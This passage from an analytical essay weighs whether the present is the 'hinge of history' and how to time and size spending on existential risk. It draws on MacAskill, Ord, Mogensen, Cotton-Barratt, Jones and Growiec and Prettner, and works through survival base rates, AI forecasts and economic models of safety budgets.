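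*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* roughly estimates the Bayes factor for evidence that we live at the hinge of history. People at the hinge would almost certainly see signs of it, but people at other times might see similar signs. Early Christians and people living through the Reformation or the world wars could have thought they were at the hinge. If one century in a hundred offers such signs, the Bayes factor is about 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000.

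### Whether the same doubts apply to the risk

Some of these doubts apply equally to high estimates of existential risk, which also rest on informal arguments about new technology. If needless alarm about trains is a reason to doubt the hinge claim, it is also a reason to lower estimates of the risk.

But the claim that risk is high doesn't have such a tiny prior. Suppose someone initially gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that existential risk this century is 1 in 6. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise this to about 9 percent, which implies at least a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The same evidence would raise the probability of the hinge claim from 1 in 100 million to only 1 in a million. So fairly weak evidence can justify worrying about existential risk even though it leaves the hinge claim very unlikely.

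In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord objected that MacAskill's way of setting the prior "proves too much". If humanity were going to end in the next century, it would not be surprising if this century or the next were the most influential. So someone who thinks there is almost no chance that we live at such a time must also think there is almost no chance of extinction soon. Ord found this suspicious, especially since the low prior depends on an assumption about how long humanity will last.

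MacAskill answers this most clearly in a correction he added to the post in March 2020. He considers it very unlikely that this is the most influential century and an enormous future lies ahead, both together. If humanity dies out soon, there is no enormous future, so he can give the combined claim a low probability without thinking extinction is unlikely.

This answers Ord's objection but creates a problem for longtermists. Suppose existential risk is severe now, people can do a lot to reduce it, and a vast, safe future will follow if they succeed. Those people would then be among the most influential who ever live. If that is almost impossible, so is this version of the time of perils hypothesis, on which much of the long-run case depends. The case based on the interests of people alive today would still hold, because it doesn't depend on a vast future.

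### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen argues that MacAskill replaces Parfit's hinge claim with a different one by assuming a vast future. If we knew that the claim was true in MacAskill's sense, we would know that humanity will survive for a very long time, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, whereas Parfit meant that it is. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the expected number of future people is vast, which allows for a substantial chance that humanity ends soon. This change makes the claim's prior probability much higher.

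To see why, suppose a host flips a coin to decide whether to invite 10 guests or 1,000, and you will be one of them either way. Your chance of being the guest the host most admires is 10 percent at the small party and 0.1 percent at the large one, so overall it is about 5 percent. Dividing 1 by the average number of guests, 505, would wrongly give about 0.2 percent. So the right prior is E(1/N), the expected value of 1/N, where N is the number of people, rather than 1/E(N).

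Mogensen supposes there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, 1 in 7,700 of them will be among the million most influential people from now on. This possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion is about 13 trillion times smaller. The expected future population barely changes, since there is still a 90 percent chance of a trillion trillion people.

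One in 77,000 is still a low probability, mostly because it is hard to stand out within one's own generation. The point is clearer if we count centuries instead of people. If there is a 10 percent chance that this century is humanity's last, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it is the most influential century from now on, because if it is the last, no others will follow.

Mogensen's correction has less effect on the conditional version that MacAskill attributes to Parfit, which applies only if humanity survives the next few centuries. If humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy, N is enormous and the prior is tiny again. But we have direct evidence that our position is unusual, because we live before humanity has left its first planet, and a random member of a galactic civilisation would have almost no chance of living that early.

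Economic growth is also unusually fast today, and it can't stay this fast forever. MacAskill thinks that if someone sees a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, they should see at least the same chance that it falls in the 10,000-year period that includes the present. Dividing that 10 percent evenly among the period's 100 centuries gives ours 0.1 percent, the bottom of the range he gave for the hinge claim in 2019.

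Ord thinks the prior should favour early times, because an early existential catastrophe rules out later ones. Humans have lived for about 2,000 centuries without one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, the chance for the next century is about 1 in 2,000. But Ord would rather measure history in lives than in years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises his prior to 5 percent, or 2.5 percent under his preferred variant of the rule.

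MacAskill objected that the rule's result depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first cities or the first computers. The rule would also have given the first human a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord replied that he wouldn't use it for strength, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. His method seems better suited to estimating the chance of a catastrophe than to ranking people by influence. A reasonable change in the prior can raise the probability of the hinge claim from 1 in 100,000 to 5 percent, so the base-rate argument can't settle whether the claim is true.

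### What humanity's survival so far shows

Ord's estimate of one in six can't apply to most past centuries. If the risk had been that high throughout human history, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been (5/6)^2000, or about 1 in 10^158. A risk of one in six must therefore be recent. The table gives the same calculation for lower risks and shows what would follow if each risk persisted.

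| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 past centuries | Average number of further centuries | Chance of lasting 1,000 more years | Chance of lasting 10,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 1 in 10^158 | 5 | 16% | 1 in 83 million |
| 5% | 1 in 10^45 | 19 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1 in 540 million | 99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 999 | 99% | 90% |

However, anyone who looks back on human history will find an unbroken record of survival, no matter how dangerous the past was, because nobody would be here to look if humanity had died out. This makes the record weaker evidence of past safety than the table suggests.

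Other evidence doesn't depend on our having survived. A typical mammal species lasts around half a million years, according to MacAskill, but a species facing a risk of one in six per century would last about 600 years. He puts the yearly chance of a major asteroid collision at about one in 100 million. Before 1945, nobody could have started a nuclear war. These are good reasons to think existential risk was low for most of human history.

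The period since 1945 is harder to judge. Even if the risk had been one in six per century, humanity would have had an 86 percent chance of surviving those 80 years, so we can learn little from its survival about how dangerous they were.

If existential risk is one in six this century, as Ord estimates, and stays at that level, humanity can expect only about five more centuries after the 2,000 centuries it has already had. If the risk soon falls to a very low level, this is a time of perils. Either way, anyone who accepts Ord's estimate must also accept that our century is very unusual in the history of the species.

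### Unusual compared with the past or with the future

Whether to spend now or save depends only on how our influence compares with that of later people. This century could be more dangerous than the 2,000 before it without being more influential than the next five. If the risk stays at one in six per century, people in the 22nd and 23rd centuries will face the same danger and may know more about how to reduce it.

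A person can accept that the risk is severe and stay neutral on the hinge claim, as long as they think several later centuries may be just as dangerous. Neutrality is difficult for someone who expects most of the danger to come from a single event in the next few decades, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and to disappear afterwards. If people can affect that event, those alive shortly before it will probably have more influence than anyone later. Ord, who attributes most of this century's risk to AI, in 2020 put the chance that this is the hinge of history at something like three-quarters.

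Severe risk is much easier to separate from the hinge claim if the risk per century is moderate. If it stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Our century would differ from the distant past but would be no more dangerous than the centuries that follow. The risk would still be serious, since a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

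A lower risk makes it easier to deny that the present is special, but it also makes a large spending programme harder to justify. A risk of one percent per century is about 0.1 percent per decade, which is no more than the cut that Shulman and Thornley expect from their whole package.

### How high the risk is

Estimates of existential risk this century range from about 1 percent to nearly 20 percent. The highest comes from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure of one in six is his own judgement. In a 2024 talk, he said that since he wrote *The Precipice*, the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He had originally put each at about 1 in 1,000, so moderate changes in either would hardly affect his total.

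The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, AI specialists gave 3 percent and superforecasters about 0.4 percent. The participants exchanged arguments for months and could win prizes, but the two groups came little closer to agreement.

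AI researchers gave similar answers when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes that bad, depending on how the question was worded. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill now works, cites this survey and the tournament as sources on humanity's chances of surviving the century.

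The superforecasters' estimate is equivalent to a risk of about 1.3 percent per century. Someone who trusts it can easily be concerned about extinction without thinking that the present is special. The experts' estimate is equivalent to about 7.6 percent per century. If that risk persisted, humanity could expect to last about 12 more centuries, so ours would be near the end of human history.

There is no good way to choose between the two groups. Superforecasters have good records on short-term questions, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Experts know more about the technologies, but people who already think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers studying it.

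### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill has since moved much closer to the hinge claim. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he warned that some set of values could soon gain permanent control of the future. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, read him as claiming that the next century or so is the most important time in human history.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained why he had become less sceptical. He had originally relied on the "outside view", expecting broad historical trends to continue and doubting that one's own time is exceptional. The "inside view" relies on a detailed understanding of what causes change. He had been informally comparing predictions made in these two ways, and thought that certain people using the inside view had been consistently right. His examples were the coronavirus pandemic, the timing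 of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI.

He also argued that the next five or ten years "really are a special time" because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He expects unusually fast progress during that growth, though he acknowledged that superforecasters don't share many of his views.

His comparison is directly relevant to the worry that people are bad at this kind of reasoning. But he said he wished he had made it more formally, and people who turned out to be right are easier to remember than those who were wrong. Forecasting a pandemic's growth over a few months is also much easier than judging which century will matter most over millions of years. His evidence is a good reason to take predictions about AI more seriously, but it gives less support to claims about the very long run.

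In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that our uncertainty about the value of the long-run future, measured by its expected variance, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of this reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as a dominant power building an AI system to enforce its constitution forever, or rulers becoming immortal and keeping power indefinitely.

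In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi make the related argument that altruists shouldn't focus on existential risk alone, because people can also substantially improve the long-term future in other ways.

Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world can still be unsure when money will do the most good. Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability that advanced AI arrives early from how much people could achieve if it does. As its title suggests, an early arrival wouldn't necessarily give people more influence over the outcome.

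MacAskill's recent view is the reverse, that the present is special but there is little risk of an empty future. In a forum comment that probably dates from early 2026, he gives a less than 1 percent chance that something by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, but a more than 50 percent chance that something by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of the civilisation that comes from Earth. He thinks that an AI system that took power from humanity would settle space itself, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another intelligent species would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable.

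The figure of less than 1 percent covers much less than existential risk, which would include a permanent AI takeover. It also leaves out most of what people alive today have to fear, since they would die whether or not another species replaced humans. But if MacAskill is right about replacement, preventing human extinction does much less for the long-run future than the usual calculations imply. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he suggests the value of preventing extinction might be 75 percent lower if other civilisations would be as good as ours.

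## Which protective measures lose value by delay

If a measure would make humanity safer from the day it starts, each year of delay is a year at the higher risk, and nobody can protect that year afterwards. This is a reason to act promptly whether or not another century is more important.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year and that some measure would halve it. Humanity's chance of surviving the next ten years is 99.0 percent without the measure and 99.5 percent with it. Delaying the measure by ten years therefore lowers the chance of survival by about 0.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to 40 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The loss would be the same if the risk were 0.1 percent in every year of human history, past and future.

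On the other hand, money saved at 5 percent grows to about 1.6 times its original value in ten years, and the larger sum might buy a larger cut in risk. Waiting means going without the measure for those ten years, but better protection in later years could make up for that. Whether it does depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish and how long the protection will be needed. The table compares buying the measure now with buying it in ten years.

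| Choice | Percentage points added to survival over 20 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Wait; the cut grows in proportion to the money | 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Wait; four times the money would double the cut | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Wait; the extra money adds nothing | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Over 20 years, waiting is worse than spending now even if returns don't diminish, because waiting uses up half the period and 1.6 times the money can't buy twice the protection. Over 50 years, the two choices are about equally good if it takes four times the money to double the protection. Over a century, waiting is better unless the extra money adds very little protection. People who care only about those now alive should give the most weight to the shorter periods.

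Some measures belong in the last row. Once a government has taken all its missiles off hair-trigger alert, 63 percent more money for that measure achieves nothing further. The government could spend the extra money on other measures, but if it chose the best one first, the others will do less good per dollar.

Other people's spending can also lower the value of saved money. *Giving now vs later for existential risk* considers the possibility that the world will recognise the importance of existential risk over the next century and spend much more on it. If so, a donor who waits will add to a much larger total, and each dollar will probably achieve less.

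### State risks and transition risks

Delay affects state risks, such as nuclear war, differently from transition risks, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

State risks accumulate for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone deflects it. People therefore have a reason, which other considerations can outweigh, to reduce state risks as soon as possible. A transition risk comes from a particular change and appears only when that change begins. Its size doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes, so there is no general presumption for or against postponing the change.

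The same entry infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks and people cause most of the total. This does not follow, since nuclear war is a man-made state risk. The conclusion may still be right on Ord's estimates, but mainly because he attributes 10 of the roughly 17 percentage points of total risk to AI.

People can postpone a transition or postpone their preparations for it. When the date of the transition is very uncertain, postponing preparations increases the risk every year, much like postponing protection against a state risk. If everybody knew that a dangerous change would come in 2045 and that a safeguard took five years to build, starting in 2027 would be no better than starting in 2040, and starting in 2041 would be useless. But people rarely know the date. Suppose the change is equally likely to come in each of the next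 30 years and has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, which the safeguard would halve. Each year of delay then adds a 1 in 30 chance that the safeguard arrives too late, which lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, equivalent to 13 million expected deaths.

Postponing superintelligence itself gives people time to make it safer, but leaves them exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery, where a patient who waits may get a better surgeon but may also die of the disease first. He cites a model by Binder in which the best time to proceed is when safety is improving at the same rate as background risk is reducing the chance of survival.

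Suppose the transition carries a 10 percent risk today, safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting the first year lowers the transition risk by half a percentage point and adds only a tenth of a point of background risk. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 30 years, until the transition risk has fallen to 2 percent. If the background risk were 0.5 percent a year, there would be hardly any reason to wait.

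Bostrom favours shorter delays, usually a few years at most, because he also counts the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of whom superintelligence might save. The waits in his model are longest when safety work progresses fairly slowly. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and waiting gains little if there is almost no progress.

The size of the background risk is in dispute. Bostrom judged it low compared with the risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book. In the same notes, Kenzi Amodei objects that astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign that any civilisation has spread among them, so some step between a star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something may destroy nearly every civilisation that gets this far.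 A rogue AI that spreads through space probably isn't the cause, because we would see that too.

This is weak evidence of a high background risk, since the hard step may be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life. A commenter also pointed out that an AI system could destroy a civilisation without then settling the universe.

Slowing technology in general can also leave people in danger for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the yearly risk depends on existing technology. If progress stops for good, the risk stays where it is, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If later technology will make people safe, reaching it sooner means fewer dangerous years. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 10 percent chance of dying out before reaching safety if that takes 100 years, and about a 5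 percent chance if it takes 50. A later abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), adds that the risk-minimising rate of progress is typically positive and may easily be high.

Faster technological progress may raise risk over the next few years even if it lowers total risk, so people who care mainly about the near term can have reason to slow it. If laws and treaties improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, faster progress can raise total risk as well. For transition risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the effect of faster progress ambiguous, partly because doing several dangerous experiments at once may be riskier than doing them one after another.

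### What to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asks which kinds of work people should do early and which they should leave for later. The main reason to work later is that people can predict the near future better than the distant future, so they can choose better work if they wait. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that a different risk mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more than research.

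Some work is worth more if people do it early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, before it trains hundreds of people for the wrong jobs. Education and better organisation bring benefits in every year that follows. Recruitment can multiply later work. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred extra hours of work, whereas money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades.

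Some work also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If each piece of research depends on the one before, hiring ten times as many researchers in the final year won't replace ten years of work. Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early, because examples from business suggested that such projects need a head start of only a couple of years.

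He concluded that for the next decade people should put more effort into choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done at that time was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on direction, skills or recruiting was worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible or draw other scientists into the field.

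Ord thought the 22nd century would quite plausibly hold more existential risk than the 21st, but he still wanted people to begin some work at once because it would take decades to produce results. So his reasons for promptness don't require ours to be the most dangerous century. However, supporters of the patient view could accept much of his advice, since MacAskill counts recruitment as investment.

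Ord's advice depended on when the danger would come. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside mainly for preparation ended in 2024.

### Preparing for risks that might come early

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted Ord's main considerations but added that a risk might arrive before the preparations produce results. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that comes in 2080, but only people working now can do anything about one that comes in five years.

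His argument relies on diminishing returns. He suggests that if nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra year of research then does ten times as much good if the world will complete 100 years of research before the deadline as if it will complete 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI. He compared work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. The value of extra work on the early case, relative to the later one, is

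(p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁),

where 1 stands for the early case and 2 for the later one. The probability of each case is p, the relevance of work done now is n, and the total work the problem will receive before its deadline is r. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave him rough estimates of the three ratios. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The early case was less than a quarter as likely as the later one, but extra work on it was worth about three times as much.

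The first model leaves out the additional work that early work can attract, which helps more if the deadline is distant. In a second model that counted only this effect, Cotton-Barratt replaced the last two ratios with the ratio of past work on the two problems, for which the median estimate was 3. This gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

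The estimates varied too much to show whether work on the early or the later case is more valuable. The lowest answers to the first three questions make work on the early case about an eighth as valuable as work on the later one, and the highest make it about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He is more convincing on the general point that an early danger can deserve more attention than its probability suggests if few people will have worked on it by the time it comes.

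He also thought people would tend to neglect such dangers because they hate looking silly. If someone spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1 percent chance of happening, the work will very probably seem wasted afterwards, even if it was a sensible precaution.

The same considerations apply to other risks. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a forum post, gives the example of climate change. If climate change causes great harm within the next decade, the reason will probably be an unforeseen feedback effect. Later, gradual warming alone could cause such harm. Preparing for each requires different work, so the post recommends dividing resources between them.

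### AI forecasts as a deadline

Forecasters on Metaculus now expect general AI much sooner than they did a few years ago. In 2022 they gave an even chance that it would arrive by 2041, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). In July 2026, they forecast the first general AI system for October 2032 and a "weakly general" system for August 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected a longer wait. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Part of the gap may be due to the institute's demanding definition, which required the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

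A donor who accepts the 2032 date has about six years. Money invested at 5 percent would grow by only a third in that time, and would come too late for any safeguard that takes years to build. A donor who accepts 2050 has about 24 years, in which the money would roughly triple, so spending some of that time on recruitment and training makes more sense. But even the later forecast, taken at face value, implies roughly a 40 percent chance that general AI arrives before 2050, and the donor should give that possibility extra weight by Cotton-Barratt's reasoning.

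A near deadline is a reason to spend soon, whether or not later centuries matter more. If people need a safeguard by 2032, a fund that pays out in 2033 can't help them build it, even if the 25th century will be the most influential in history. A donor might decide to save for the 25th century instead of working on AI, but anyone who wants to make the arrival of general AI safer has to do so beforehand. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, models when to spend money for this purpose and concludes that funders should probably increase their spending immediately.

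Advanced AI could bring other deadlines forward. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a scenario in which a century of discoveries happens in a decade. At that pace, the 38 years scientists took to understand the global consequences of nuclear war would shrink to about four, but governments may not be able to negotiate treaties ten times as fast. If so, they would have to start earlier, possibly before anyone knew exactly which weapons the treaties should cover.

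### When delay is better

Delay is better if early work would probably go to the wrong thing or close off options that people will want later. Suppose two safeguards cost the same but only one of them works, and it would halve a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Experts are 60 percent confident that the first one works, and a two-year study will settle the question. Buying the first one now cuts the risk by an average of 0.03 percentage points a year. Waiting for the study gives up two years of protection but then cuts the risk by 0.05 points a year. Waiting is therefore better if people will need protection for more than five years from now, and buying now is better if they will need it for less.

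This assumes that the first purchase is final. If people can afford to switch, they should buy the first safeguard now and replace it if the study shows that it doesn't work. So uncertainty about what works is a much stronger reason to wait when an early choice is hard to reverse.

Some early choices can do harm. Ord warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its original values or collapse. Cotton-Barratt worried that if people warned too confidently that AI was about to arrive and it didn't, they would find it harder to get attention for the more likely danger later on. Bostrom thinks that poorly implemented pauses in AI development could do more harm than good. A permanent treaty written for today's technology could ban something that people later need for their protection.

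Most of the measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend don't commit anyone in this way. A government that takes its missiles off hair-trigger alert lowers a state risk immediately and can reverse the decision. A wastewater monitoring network takes years to build, but it can detect pathogens that nobody has thought of yet. Research on a particular AI design is riskier to fund if the danger is decades away, because engineers may have abandoned the design by then. Training researchers is safer, since they can move to a different problem.

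## How much spending the risk justifies

As with the faulty wiring, how much people should spend on a risk depends on how much the spending would reduce it, as well as on the risk's size. Suppose every American faces a 1 percent chance of dying in some catastrophe. If a life is valued at $10 million, each of them should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to remove the risk entirely, but no amount of spending can do that. Suppose the first $100 per person would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the next $1,000 by another 0.1 points, and a further $10,000 by only 0.05 points. A cut of 0.1 points is worth $10,000 and a cut of 0.05 points is worth $5,000. The third cut would cost more than it is worth, so people should spend only $1,100 each, even though a risk of 0.8 percent remains.

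In this example, the willingness to pay to remove the risk is $100,000 and the best budget for reducing it is $1,100. Willingness to pay depends on the size of the risk and the value of what people would lose. The best budget also depends on how much each additional dollar reduces the risk. Economists have published figures for both, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates a best budget. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers a single danger that arrives in ten years and people who care only about themselves. If they spend X years' worth of national output in total, the remaining risk is

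δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X],

where δ is the initial risk, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's entire output would remove. In his baseline, δ is 1 percent and both φ and ξ are one half, so a whole year's output would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Nobody has measured φ or ξ, and Jones tries a wide range of values.

| Change from the baseline | Best budget, as a share of output each year |
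|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also care about as many future people as are alive now | 29.5% |

Making the measures more effective can lower the best budget, because people can then buy most of the available protection for less money.

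Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Jones still claims in the published chapter's abstract that spending at least 1 percent of output a year makes sense in most of his scenarios. But he says in Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school that he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

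For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of output during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He grants there is little reason to think this was the best amount.

Jones's budgets are too large for his own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but his equation counts ten years of spending as one.

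If all ten years of cost are counted, the risk has to be ten times larger to justify the same budget. Spending 15.8 percent of output would require a 10 percent risk, and spending 8.3 percent would require a 5 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk, even the first dollar would return only about 42 cents, so the best budget would be zero. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. In the simulations, it would be worthwhile in roughly 15 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

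This doesn't show that people should spend nothing on a 1 percent risk, because Jones's baseline assumption about how much spending reduces risk is pessimistic. By his formula, $400 billion would lower a 1 percent risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package, which also costs $400 billion, would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, 20 times as much. Both figures are guesses. The first $400 billion is clearly worth spending if Shulman and Thornley's guess is right and clearly not if Jones's is, even though both use similar values for a life.

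### Giving up 93.9 percent of consumption

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much consumption a planner acting for humanity would give up to prevent AI from causing human extinction. In their scenario, AI systems take over all important decisions. There is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies immediately and, if they survive, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies 50 years later. If the systems' goals remain compatible with human welfare, consumption grows by 30 percent a year forever. The planner would give up 93.9 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks, or 87.5 percent to remove only the immediate one.

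The result depends on relative risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner set θ to 1 for this calculation, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The share of consumption that the planner would keep in exchange for removing an immediate risk p is then

e^(−p × (ln C + g/ρ)),

where C is current consumption as a multiple of subsistence, g is the growth rate, and ρ is the discount rate. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, g/ρ is 10, and Growiec and Prettner's results imply that ln C is about 10.8. For a 10 percent risk, the planner would keep e^(−2.08), or 12.5 percent.

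The assumed growth makes the sacrifice less extreme than it sounds. People who kept only 6.1 percent of their consumption would be back at today's level in about nine years and would then keep getting richer. Slower growth makes the future less valuable and the sacrifice more painful, so the planner would give up less. A higher discount rate would also reduce the amount. The table shows the share of consumption the planner would give up each year to remove an immediate risk and an equal risk 50 years later.

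| Growth and discount rate | Two 10% risks | Two 1% risks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% growth, 1% discount rate | 99.9% | 52.4% |
| 30% growth, 3% discount rate | 93.9% | 24.9% |
| 30% growth, 5% discount rate | 85.2% | 17.6% |
| 5% growth, 3% discount rate | 78.6% | 14.5% |
| 5% growth, 5% discount rate | 72.2% | 12.1% |

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk the planner would accept for the faster growth. With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and θ at 1, the planner would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. With θ at 1.5, which they consider more realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent. In that case there is a ceiling on how good a life can be, however rich people get, and today's consumption already brings people so close to it that growth can add very little.

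But how close people are to the ceiling depends on how much subsistence costs. If average consumption is $47,000 a year, Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that subsistence costs about $1 a year. If it cost $1,000 instead, growth could improve life much more, and by the same formula the planner would accept a risk of about 9 percent. Subsistence at $1 a year is hard to believe, so the 0.28 percent limit deserves little weight.

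Jones asked the same question in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a 2024 paper in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. A forum commentary on the paper adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for economic growth without advanced AI. Both give people better alternatives to taking the risk, and according to the commentary, allowing for growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

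Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity spends far too little on AI safety. Their figures don't establish this, because in their calculation the payment is certain to eliminate the risk. A planner who would give up 93.9 percent of consumption for complete safety should still spend nothing on research that has no effect. The figures do show that a very large budget would be justified if the spending were effective.

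### Whether fear of extinction makes people spend less

So far the discount rate has been fixed, but the risk of extinction may itself change it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it.

Suppose that each year a person has a chance m of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), so both risks lower it in the same way. Someone who cares equally about their descendants, and whose family stays the same size, multiplies it only by 1 − M, because a child replaces each person who dies from ordinary causes, while extinction leaves no descendants.

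Most of the existential risk estimates that people discuss reduce the value of future benefits only slightly. A risk of one in six per century, or about 0.18 percent a year, reduces the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 9 percent. A risk of 2 percent a year would reduce it by 64 percent.

Prevention can also achieve more when the risk is higher. Suppose people discount at 3 percent a year for other reasons, and a measure would cut this year's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 0.1 percent every year, the measure adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of surviving this year, and survival is worth about 32 discounted years. If the risk is 1 percent, the measure adds 0.1 points and survival is worth 25 discounted years. The measure is therefore about eight times as valuable at the higher risk. The paradox holds for measures that cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, and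 for investments such as new railways that don't affect the risk at all. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases where people believe a measure will succeed.

Growiec and Prettner offer the paradox mainly as a description of how societies behave, and they think binding treaties and more farsighted institutions could correct the resulting neglect. The description is speculative, because they derive it from a model and don't test whether people who fear extinction invest less. It also can't explain much of the neglect so far. By their own account, governments now act as if the risk were almost zero, and people can't become impatient because of a risk they ignore. As advice, the calculation supports giving less weight to benefits that people may not live to enjoy, but it is no reason to refuse a measure that is still worth its cost after that adjustment.

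### When prevention means slower science
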